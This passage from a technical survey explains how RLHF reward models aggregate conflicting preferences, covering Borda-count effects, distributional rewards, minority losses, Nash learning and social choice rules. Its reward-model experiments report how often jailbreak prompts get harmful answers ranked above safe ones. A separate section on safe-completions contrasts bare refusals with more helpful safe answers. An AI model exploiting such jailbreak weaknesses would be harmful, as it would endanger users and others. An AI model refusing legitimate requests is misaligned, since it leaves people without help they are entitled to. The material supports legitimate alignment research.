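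The reward model learns only from these shares, so the theorem that a pooled reward ranks options by Borda count applies whether the pooled data comes from different users or different instructions.

Pooling preserves the rankings that all the contexts agree on. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves this for pairs of recorded behaviours that every context ranks in the same order. If a context ranks *a* above *b*, then *a* beats *b* and everything that *b* beats, so *a* has the higher Borda count in each context and therefore in the pooled data. If raters under both instructions prefer a polite answer to a rude one, the pooled reward also ranks the polite answer higher, provided that the reward model is flexible enough and has enough data.

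### A mild preference against a strong need

When preferences differ between contexts, the pooled reward can fail to reflect how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The company trains it on customers' choices, some of which concern information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from higher-income families and would rather read about something else. The values below are invented and assume an 80/20 split between the groups.

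| Students | Share | Answer with grant information | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80% | 9 | 10 |
| Low income | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| Average value | | 11.2 | 8 |

The answer with grant information is worth 3.2 points more on average. But if everyone chooses consistently, 80% of the choices favor the answer without it, and that answer's pooled reward is higher by log(80/20), or 1.39. Training then teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, so most students avoid a minor annoyance while the others may lose their way of paying for college.

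Noisy choices help a little because they let the data reflect some of the strength of a preference. If the students follow the Bradley-Terry model, those with higher incomes, for whom the two answers differ by only one point, pick the answer without the grant 73% of the time. That answer still wins 58% of all choices, but the grant answer would win if the difference for these students were less than about half a point. However, a student who gains 20 points from the grant answer and one who gains 200 both choose it practically every time.

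Ratings can carry more of this information. If each student reported the value of each answer, a reward fitted by squared error would learn the average value, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call the expected utility. But real rating scales limit this advantage. On a scale from 1 to 5, a low-income student can rate the two answers at most four points apart. If each higher-income student rated them one point apart in the other direction, the averages would tie.

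### When the pooled order matches the average

Comparisons do give the right order in some cases. A user's deviation on an option is the value she places on it minus its average value over all users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks options by average value if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across options and meet a mild condition that rules out odd distributions. Under these conditions, a user's deviation on one option doesn't help predict her deviation on another, and no option divides people more than any other does.

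The proof compares two options, a and b, where a has the higher average. Against any third option, a's deviations behave just like b's, so a's higher average gives it at least as good a chance of winning as b. Option a also beats b more than half the time, so its Borda count must be higher.

The condition is more plausible when users differ by personal quirks than when they fall into camps. It cannot hold if there are only two types of consistent user and they disagree, because a user's deviation on one option reveals her type and therefore her deviation on all the others. It fails for two instructions for the same reason. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. If one group values every option two points more than the other group does, the deviations are dependent, but both groups rank the options the same way, so pooling does no harm.

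The pooled reward can put options in the wrong order even when the majority and the average agree. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, most users prefer A to each rival, and Siththaranjan and colleagues gave A an average value of 6 and B 2.8, but the pooled reward still puts B first.

A better fitting method cannot solve the problem in general, because comparisons alone cannot always reveal which option has the higher average value. The paper proves this with two populations in which option a is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, option b is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. If users always choose the option they value more, b wins exactly half the comparisons in both populations. Any method that always returns the same answer for the same data must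 therefore get the order wrong in one of them, even with unlimited data.

If these users followed the Bradley-Terry model instead, b would win 61% of comparisons in the first population and 39% in the second, which would be enough to tell the two populations apart. But developers would have to know how noisy each rater is, because a careless rater with strong preferences can make the same choices as a careful rater with weak ones.

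The missing information can also lead a single reward model to rank a good compromise too low. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), a system must use one strategy for three different questions, so the question acts as the hidden context. Strategy C, the compromise, is second best on every question and has the highest total value. Strategy A is best on two questions and worst on the third. A gets 4 points under the Borda count and C gets 3, so standard training selects A.

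### Percentiles in place of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show what happens to the values themselves. The Borda count of an option is

BC(a) = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

where F_z turns a value into a percentile, the share of all options that are worth less in that context (with ties counted as half). Expected utility is the same average without F_z. A pooled reward therefore ranks an option by its average percentile, and its average value doesn't enter.

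If a user's values follow a normal distribution, an option one standard deviation above her average is at the 84th percentile, one at two standard deviations is at the 98th, and one at four is only about two points higher. Very good and very bad options therefore count for less in a Borda count than in an average of values. Suppose low-income students, who make up a fifth of users, put the grant answer at the top of a long list and everyone else puts it at the 40th percentile. Its Borda count is 0.52, so it ranks below an answer that everybody puts at the 55th percentile, however much the grant is worth to the students who need it.

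Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be "quite dangerous" to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. The average gives strong preferences their full weight, so if 1% of users would each gain 200 points from a hateful answer and the other 99% would each lose 2, it favours the hateful answer. The percentile limits how far a small group can shift the result, whether the shift would be helpful or harmful.

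Users still have an incentive to lie, a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections. In the A, B, C example, B leads A by 65% to 60%, partly because A's supporters rank B above C. If a little over a tenth of all users, drawn from A's supporters, pretend to prefer C to B, B's overall rate drops below 60% and A wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that direct preference optimisation has the same aggregation problem, because it includes no theory of whose preferences count. The argument shows only that raters could gain by lying, and a paid rater who compares random pairs may have neither the information nor the motive to do so.

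### One model for both sets of labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF to test how much harm hidden context does in practice. With the original labels it did little, because the context was not really hidden. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, and most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model trained on both could infer the instruction from the prompt and apply the matching standard.

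The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. Under the original instruction, its labels matched the human labels 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their crowdworkers. The conflict in the experiment is partly artificial, and many of the labels come from GPT-3.5 rather than from people.

They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model, into reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each of the 187 prompts had one safe and one harmful answer, from ChatGPT and Claude. They counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

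| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels alone rarely preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, but it was no better than chance at recognising a helpful answer. Adding the helpfulness labels restored most of that ability, but the model then preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that pooling labels collected under two competing instructions is one cause of jailbreaks.

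The 25.1% rate lies between the other two rates, but that doesn't show that the model learned an average of the other two models. The rate is a count of 47 pairs out of 187, and many different sets of scores could produce it. A model that copied the helpfulness model on a random 44% of prompts and the harmlessness model on the rest would be expected to reach the same rate with no intermediate scores. Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed zero, so one model's score for an answer can't meaningfully be said to lie between the scores from two others. In addition, each test pair contains only a full harmful answer and a safe one, with no partial answer that could have won as a compromise.

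Siththaranjan and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on such a reward, though they expected that one would give the harmful answers. Anthropic had trained chatbots on both parts of the original data, and these were helpful and much less harmful than chatbots trained on helpfulness alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports the same advantage. Those chatbots learned from data in which the prompt usually revealed which instruction applied, which probably made the conflict easier to handle.

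The conflict was uneven in more recent experiments with the original labels. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The table shows how often the models preferred the correct answer in four of the tests.

| Test | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
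| Ordinary requests (AlpacaEval, easy) | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 19% | 99% | 87% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0% | 96% | 42% |
| Answering safe requests that sound unsafe | 91% | 6% | 64% |

On ordinary requests, the combined models did as well as the helpfulness models. They handled offensive requests nearly as well as the harmlessness models did, but got most of the dangerous ones wrong. They seem to apply one standard or the other depending on the prompt, more than a compromise between the two on every prompt. Even when the combined models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models, as one would expect from conflicting labels.

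Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons most active for each instruction and found that about half were the same. Switching off these shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off those specific to one instruction lowered it by about a point at most. They then copied the shared neurons' activity from the specialised models into the combined ones. On harmlessness tests, activity from the helpfulness models and from the harmlessness models tended to push the results in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests the effect was close to zero, so the evidence that the two instructions compete for the same neurons comes only from the harmlessness tests, although the paper's conclusion covers both.

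### Learning a spread of scores

Developers who didn't record the instruction can still try to detect that something is hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each option a range of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the loss when a beats b is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

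Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a random draw from a's scores exceeds a random draw from b's. If a's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, that chance is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it falls to 64%. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores between 0 and 1, so its distribution can have several peaks.

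Comparisons don't include a spread, so the model has to infer it from patterns across pairs. In the simulation described earlier, users disagree about options above 0.8. Such an option wins half its comparisons with a poor option at 0.1 and half with a good one at 0.7. No single score can fit both results, but a wide spread can, and DPL did assign wide spreads to these options. One pair would not be enough, because if raters split evenly between two answers, either answer could be the one that divides people.

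To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers use

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

An r² near 1 means that the options account for nearly all the variation in scores. The version that learns a mean and a standard deviation gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, r² is lower for the combined labels than for either set alone. The absolute numbers mean little, because 0.53 is the result for the combined labels in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other. Noise also lowers r², so a low value doesn't prove that the raters followed two instructions.

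The researchers used the spread to choose answers cautiously. They ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is μ − 2.33σ. A harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 then gets −1.33, while a safe answer with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.10 and ranks higher.

| Reward model trained on both sets of labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
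|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since both versions did worse than a single score when they ranked responses by the mean. With 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 20.3% could be chance, but the fall to 13.4% probably isn't. The version that reached 13.4% was two points less accurate on helpfulness than the single score.

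A cautious rule suits jailbreaks because the developers know which side of the disagreement they want to win. In the Pell Grant table, the lowest value is 9 for the answer with grant information and 0 for the answer without it, so a cautious rule includes the grant. If low-income students valued the two answers at 30 and 10 instead of 20 and 0, the difference between the answers would not change for any student, and neither would anyone's choices. But the lowest values would be 9 and 10, so the rule would leave the grant out. The developers could not tell which case they were in from comparisons between these two answers.

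### Distributional rewards since then

The loss with a mean and a standard deviation has done poorly with real raters. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train a model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the model predicted raters' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% to 68% for Bradley-Terry models. They object that the loss draws the two answers' scores independently, although the same person judges both and will tend to rate similar answers alike. Their version allows for this correlation and also learns from ties and from how strong each preference was. It matched the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry models and was better at finding disputed pairs, with an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing. The original loss had performed about as well as a single score on HH-RLHF, so its poor results here may depend on the data or the training.

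A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it represents an answer that half the raters love and half hate as one broad hump. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings, much like categorical DPL, and presents this as a way to represent annotator disagreement. It reports gains of 2.9% to 7.4% on standard reward model tests. Those tests have one correct choice per question, so the gains do not show whether the predicted probabilities match real disagreement.

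Wang and colleagues made that check for their own model by comparing its scores with repeated human ratings of the same answers. The model generates scores by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, and its score distributions can have any number of peaks. For helpfulness, the predicted and actual distributions were 0.80 points apart on average on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 when one overall distribution was used for every answer. For correctness, the model was closer than that baseline by this measure but slightly worse by two others.

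Penalizing uncertainty helped much less here than it had on jailbreaks. Ranking answers by μ − 0.4σ instead of μ improved the choice of the best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. This penalty is far milder than a 1% quantile, and the tests were not built around a conflict between two instructions. Letting the model decline to judge the 30% of cases where it was least certain helped more, by 5 to 7 points on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. A chatbot trained on the new reward scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained on two existing reward models. This small gain in general quality doesn't show how the chatbot treats questions that divide people.

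### Keeping the instructions apart

Developers write the instructions themselves, so they can avoid hiding them from the reward model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked raters to rank every pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and fitted a separate model to each set of rankings. When the question is how to become a serial killer, one answer ranks first for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and the data keeps both rankings. The developers then have to decide openly how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

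Different trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness can produce visibly different behaviour. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trains language models on both goals with explicit weights and shows sample answers to a request for sexually explicit writing. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model refused. With equal weights, it refused the explicit content but offered a romantic scene with more attention to the characters. The second answer is a compromise from a trained chatbot, but it is a single example, and the developers chose the weights.

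OpenAI has made this kind of middle answer a goal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. One model scores an answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its safety s from 0 to 1 against a written policy, and the reward is the product

r = h × s

A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours it. A refusal can also get a higher h if it includes an explanation and a good alternative.

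A single pooled reward could produce the same result. Suppose helpfulness raters rank the dangerous answer first, the overview second and the refusal last, while harmlessness raters judge the overview and the refusal equally safe and the dangerous answer worse. With equal numbers of labels from each group, the overview wins 62.5% of its comparisons, the dangerous answer 50% and the refusal 37.5%. But if the harmlessness raters always prefer the refusal to the overview, all three tie. With separate scores, the result does not depend on how the harmlessness raters rank two safe answers.

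Yuan and colleagues tested trained chatbots on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse unsafe requests and the other trained with the new method. The new method's answers were safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. These are the company's own results, and the two models were trained on different example answers as well as different rewards. The comparison shows that a chatbot can learn a useful middle answer when its developers reward one, but not how much of the gain came from scoring helpfulness and safety separately.

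## A majority and a minority: who bears the loss

When two instructions conflict, the developers who wrote them can decide how much each should count. When two groups of people disagree, the weights often depend on how many members of each group happened to give feedback. If one policy has to serve everybody, the smaller group usually loses more, and researchers disagree about what the developers owe that group.

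### The smaller group's loss

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They pick one group and compare two policies by that group's own reward. One policy maximises the group's reward, minus the usual penalty for leaving the starting model. The other maximises the pooled reward, minus the same penalty. The difference is the group's "alignment gap", and they derive a minimum for it that is proportional to

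ε × (1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how much its choices differ from everyone else's. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice rates. The minimum gap therefore grows as the group gets smaller or its choices differ more from everyone else's.

The pooled fit approximates the average choice rates, with each group weighted by its share. A small group with unusual tastes has choice rates far from that average. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the pooled weights must differ from the group's own weights, which leads to a different policy and a lower reward for the group. This last step depends on the squared distance between the weights, but the published proof omits the square. Restoring it makes the bound smaller and proportional to ε² × (1 − η)². For an 80/20 split, (1 − η)² is 0.64 for the minority and 0.04 for the majority. The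 proof also assumes that one reward can match the average choice rates exactly, which is not always possible, as the 60/40 hand calculation showed.

The direction of the result is still plausible. But the result reflects the use of a single policy as much as the use of a single reward, because the benchmark is a policy made for one group. If two groups want different things, no shared policy can be best for both, however the developers choose it.

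In the first experiment, 80% of the choices favoured the more positive of two film reviews and 20% favoured the shorter. A GPT-2 model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The two groups' preferences hardly conflicted, because each group was indifferent to what the other cared about and a review can be both very positive and short. A flexible pooled reward should score such a review highest, so the extra length probably came from how the reward was fitted or how the model was trained.

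In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated users whose preferences really conflicted. For example, some wanted answers that a schoolchild could follow, while others wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the ratio of users changed. Chakraborty and colleagues also report an overall accuracy that weights both groups equally, which falls from 69% to 57%. The last column here weights each group by its share of users instead.

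| Ratio of users | Larger group | Smaller group | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

The smaller group loses 22 points when the ratio reaches 2:1, and only 7 more by 10:1. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which even a slim majority decides the order of a contested pair. Users are on average no worse off at 10:1 than at 1:1, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the minority's loss.

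### Maximising the lowest reward

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the policy for whichever group is worst off. Their algorithm sorts users into a chosen number of groups and fits a reward model to each, much as the exoskeleton method did with good-or-bad labels. Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest expected reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

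The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's taste, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

| What the group wants | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchild level (larger group) | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| PhD level (smaller group) | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Concise (larger group) | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Informative (smaller group) | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
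| Friendly and funny (larger group) | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Unfriendly (smaller group) | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

With a 10:1 ratio, training on a single reward made the model worse than its starting point for all three minorities. MaxMin did better for every group. But it seems to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairer comparison is the 1:1 column, where it leads by 1 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Much of the minority's improvement may therefore come from balancing the data, which developers can do with a single reward if they know who belongs to which group.

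The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. A group whose scores are all arbitrarily high may therefore never count as the worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model would fix this, but it would not determine how many points of one group's reward are worth a point of another's.

### Distortion

Protecting minorities may be asking a lot of a method that cannot even serve people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine that weaker requirement. They suppose that each user gives every option a utility between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability

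1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

β measures how reliably people's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0, every choice is a coin toss. If people pick their worst possible option over their best 1% of the time, β is log 99, or about 4.6.

The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all populations, of the ratio

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

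A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the policy can deliver as little as half of what was possible. In the following example, β is 4.6.

| Users | Number | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 82 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | | 0.18 | 0.082 |

Members of the minority pick A 99% of the time, while members of the majority barely care and pick B 61% of the time. Overall, users pick B 50.4% of the time, so the pooled reward for B is about 0.02 higher, and a policy trained without a penalty always gives B. Option A would have produced 2.2 times as much utility as B. The Pell Grant example had the same pattern.

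A cleverer method would not help much. Gölz and colleagues construct a population like this one with many options, of which only one has the minority's strong support, and balance the groups so that every pair splits 50/50. The data then contain no trace of which option is special. If each user supplies one comparison, every method must have a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

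which is about β/2 when β is large. It is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and 1.08 at β = 1. Noisier people make the worst case milder because their choice rates rise almost in proportion to the strength of their preferences. If everyone always picked the option she valued more, the worst case would grow at least with the square root of the number of options.

### Nash learning

One method reaches this limit. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, replaces the reward model with a preference model. This network takes two answers and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it doesn't need to give each answer a single score. Training then looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′:

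maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

In this game, two players each choose a policy, and the solution is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching. One practical version draws one answer from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and starting policies. It uses the predicted chance that the first answer beats the second as the reward.

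The proof of the guarantee is short. For any two policies, the first one's win rate satisfies

win rate − ½ ≤ β × (U₁/4 − ℓU₂), with ℓ = (1/(1 + e^(−β)) − ½)/β

where U₁ and U₂ are the policies' average utilities. Let the first be the Nash policy and the second the one with the highest average utility. No rival beats the Nash policy more than half the time, so the left side is at least zero. Then U₂/U₁ can be at most 1/(4ℓ), which is exactly the limit above.

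The table compares the methods. Limiting how far the policy may drift from the starting model has the same effect here as the usual penalty.

| Method | Worst case, free to leave the starting model | Worst case, kept near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Reward model or direct preference optimisation | at least about β, at most of order β² | exponential in β, or unbounded |

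Halpern and colleagues explain that, with the penalty, the fair benchmark for Nash learning is the best policy that stays as close to the starting model as the trained one does. The "unbounded" entry applies when developers draw the two answers in a pair together instead of independently. How pairs are chosen also matters for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with the same Bradley-Terry fit and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

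Nash learning has the best guarantee, but its result can still be bad. In the example with 18 and 82 users, it also picks B, because B wins slightly more than half the comparisons. With only two options, RLHF and Nash learning make the same choice. If a group makes up just over half the population, both methods pick that group's favourite every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its main objection to both.

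### How the starting model makes things worse

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the policy can give. The numbers below are adapted from the construction by Gölz and colleagues, again with β at 4.6.

| Users | Share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

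Suppose 98% of the answers in the comparison data are C, perhaps because a stronger model wrote them, and A and B make up 1% each. B beats C in 4.9% of their comparisons because of the minority, while A beats C in only 4.4%. People prefer A to B 69% of the time, but they rarely compare the two, so the pooled reward ranks B above A.

This would do no harm if the policy could give C, which ranks far above both A and B. But if the starting model almost never writes C and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training moves the policy from A to B. The average utility then falls to about a fifth of what it would be with A, and this time the majority bears the loss. Nash learning would compare A with B directly and choose A.

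The case is artificial. Developers often draw the comparisons from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues know only the milder lower bound of about β there. The guarantees also describe the worst possible population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study a more ordinary case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. Nash learning's distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28.

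Brodkey and colleagues were interested in that group because the guarantee for Nash learning covers only the population as a whole. Their own method takes a list of groups, which may overlap, lets the policy treat them differently, and extends the guarantee to each one. It lowered the figure for coffee to 1.08. Some of the loss comes from using a single policy, as when a robot serves two users with different goals and doesn't know which one it is serving.

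### What should one policy do?

When the policy can't treat users differently, someone has to choose a rule. Suppose 60% of users value option A at 10 and option B at 0, and the other 40% value B at 10 and A at 0. All users give a middle option M the same value and always choose the option they value more. The table shows what each rule selects when M is worth 7 and when it is worth 3.

| Rule | M is worth 7 | M is worth 3 |
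|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward or Nash learning | A | A |
| Highest average utility | M | A |
| Best result for the worst-off group | M | A or B, by coin toss |
| Improvement for every user, judged from rankings | the starting policy | the starting policy |
| Random choice in proportion to first choices | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% |

The rankings are the same in both columns, so no method can distinguish the columns from consistent comparisons alone. If the users instead choose noisily, with utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and β at 4.6, M beats A in 50.5% of comparisons when M is worth 7. The pooled reward and Nash learning then both pick M in the first column and A in the second, which are also the options with the highest average utility.

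**Average utility** gives each person's gains and losses the same weight. The usual complaint is that it can leave a minority with nothing, as it does in the second column. Gölz and colleagues accept this and describe a high average as necessary but not sufficient. The average is also hard to use in practice because anonymous comparisons do not determine it, as already seen with hidden context. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation does not recover it either.

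**Protecting the worst-off** gives both groups 7 in the first column and an expected 5 each in the second. This can greatly lower the average. If the minority were 1% of users, always giving A would average 9.9 in the second column, but the rule would still require a coin toss, giving everyone an expected 5. A defender can reply that a small group with no alternative may deserve that protection, especially when its safety or livelihood is at stake. The argument is weaker for tastes in humour. The rule's result also depends on how the developers define the groups, since splitting off a tiny group with extreme wishes can change the whole policy.

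**Improving the outcome for every user** avoids trading one person's loss for another's gain. In *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026) accept a new policy only if, for each user, its expected reward is at least as high as the starting policy's under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking of outputs. Moving probability from one output to another always meets this condition if every user ranks the second output at least as high as the first. Their algorithm takes users in random order and, for each, moves probability to that user's top-ranked output from outputs that every user ranks lower.

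The test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Two users liked short routes, but only one of them minded crossing certain grey regions. The table shows how much each user's reward changed from the starting policy, in standard deviations.

| Method | User 1 | User 2 | Both, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the users' true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Self-play on preferences | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
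| Stochastic dominance | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only the new method helped both users. Self-play, which is similar to Nash learning, achieved a higher combined reward but left the second user worse off. The weighted sum optimised the true rewards directly, so it should have had the highest combined reward. Its poor result probably reflects a training problem.

The method could improve on the starting policy when both groups liked short routes. In the example with A, B and M, the groups rank the options in opposite orders, so the method can't change the policy at all. If the starting policy gives each option a third of the time and M is worth 7, both groups get an average of 5.67. Always giving M would raise that to 7 for everyone, but the rule forbids it because the same rankings would also fit users who value M at almost nothing. The rule also protects whatever the starting policy happened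 to favour, so if a minority's favourite starts with 5% of the probability, the rule doesn't entitle that minority to more.

Randomising between favourites gives each group a chance of getting its first choice equal to its share of the population. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship, because it is the same as drawing one person at random and giving everyone her first choice. Its advantages are that a small change in the population changes the policy only slightly, and that no one gains by lying about her favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that resists manipulation.

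But pairwise data may not show what people's favourites are. Suppose half the users rank three options A, M, B and half rank them B, M, A. Every pair splits 50/50. The pairs split the same way if half rank them M, A, B and half B, A, M, even though half the users now like M best and nobody did before. Kim and colleagues therefore work out what share of users could have each option as their favourite, given the comparisons. Anyone whose favourite is A picks A in every pair that includes it, so the share of users who like A best can't exceed A's lowest vote share in any pair. Their policy uses such limits to treat each option's supporters roughly in proportion to their numbers. Developers could also ask people for their favourites.

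The more serious objection is that a lottery may be worse for everyone. In the first column of the table, the lottery gives the majority an expected 6 and the minority an expected 4, while M gives both groups 7.

### When a compromise is fair

That comparison is the best argument for a middle option. Some decisions apply to everyone, such as where to put the fruit bowl in a shared kitchen, and a public service may need a single default answer. If each group finds the middle option nearly as good as its favourite, both give up little by choosing it and avoid the outcome they most dislike. It shouldn't be rejected just because nobody ranks it first. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* even treats failing to choose the compromise as the problem to worry about, since its compromise had the highest total utility but the Borda count didn't select it.

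Neither of the two baselines in Farajzadeh and colleagues' experiment settled on a compromise, although they say that existing methods typically look for a single "compromise" output. The weighted reward collapsed onto one kind of route, and self-play mostly ignored the grey regions but sometimes went round them. Only the stochastic-dominance policy included a range of trade-offs in between, and both users were better off for it.

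The compromise is bad when nobody values the middle option much, as with the collision that lies between two safe manoeuvres, or M when it is worth 3. The rankings are the same whether the compromise is good or bad, so developers need to find out how much people value the middle option before defending it as fair.

Developers also need to know that they have made a choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that many learning systems already apply unexamined voting rules, because the loss function determines how conflicting preferences are combined. A team that fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to pooled comparisons has adopted something close to the Borda count, even if it meant to stay neutral. A city council that chose a compromise between two proposals would have to explain its decision to both sides. A development team can do the same by stating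 its rule, reporting each group's result alongside the average, and asking the people who lost whether they could accept the outcome.

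## Whether separate users can be recovered from pooled choices

To report each group's result, developers need to know which groups exist. Anonymous pairwise choices may not be enough to identify them, even with unlimited data. Developers can learn more about users from rankings of several options, or from several choices they can trace to one person.

### Three populations with the same pairwise data

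Pairwise choices may not reveal which of three options, A, B and C, is the compromise, just as they may not reveal people's favourites. In one population, half the users rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so B is the compromise. In another, half rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A, so C is the compromise. In a third, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In all three populations, choices between any two options split evenly on average.

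| | A, B, C and C, B, A | A, C, B and B, C, A | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for every pair | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Compromise option | B | C | none |
| Favourite of the three | A 50%, C 50% | A 50%, B 50% | 33% each |
| Users who pick B over C, among those who pick A over B | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A developer who wanted to offer the compromise would have to choose B in the first population and C in the second, but the pairwise data are identical. Full rankings would distinguish the populations, because the first two each produce only two of the six possible orders, while the indifferent users produce all six equally often. In this example, asking people for their favourite of the three options would also be enough.

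A "no preference" button would reveal the indifferent population, but it wouldn't separate the other two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity in general. Disagreement in pairwise data may come from lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by forced choices, or both.

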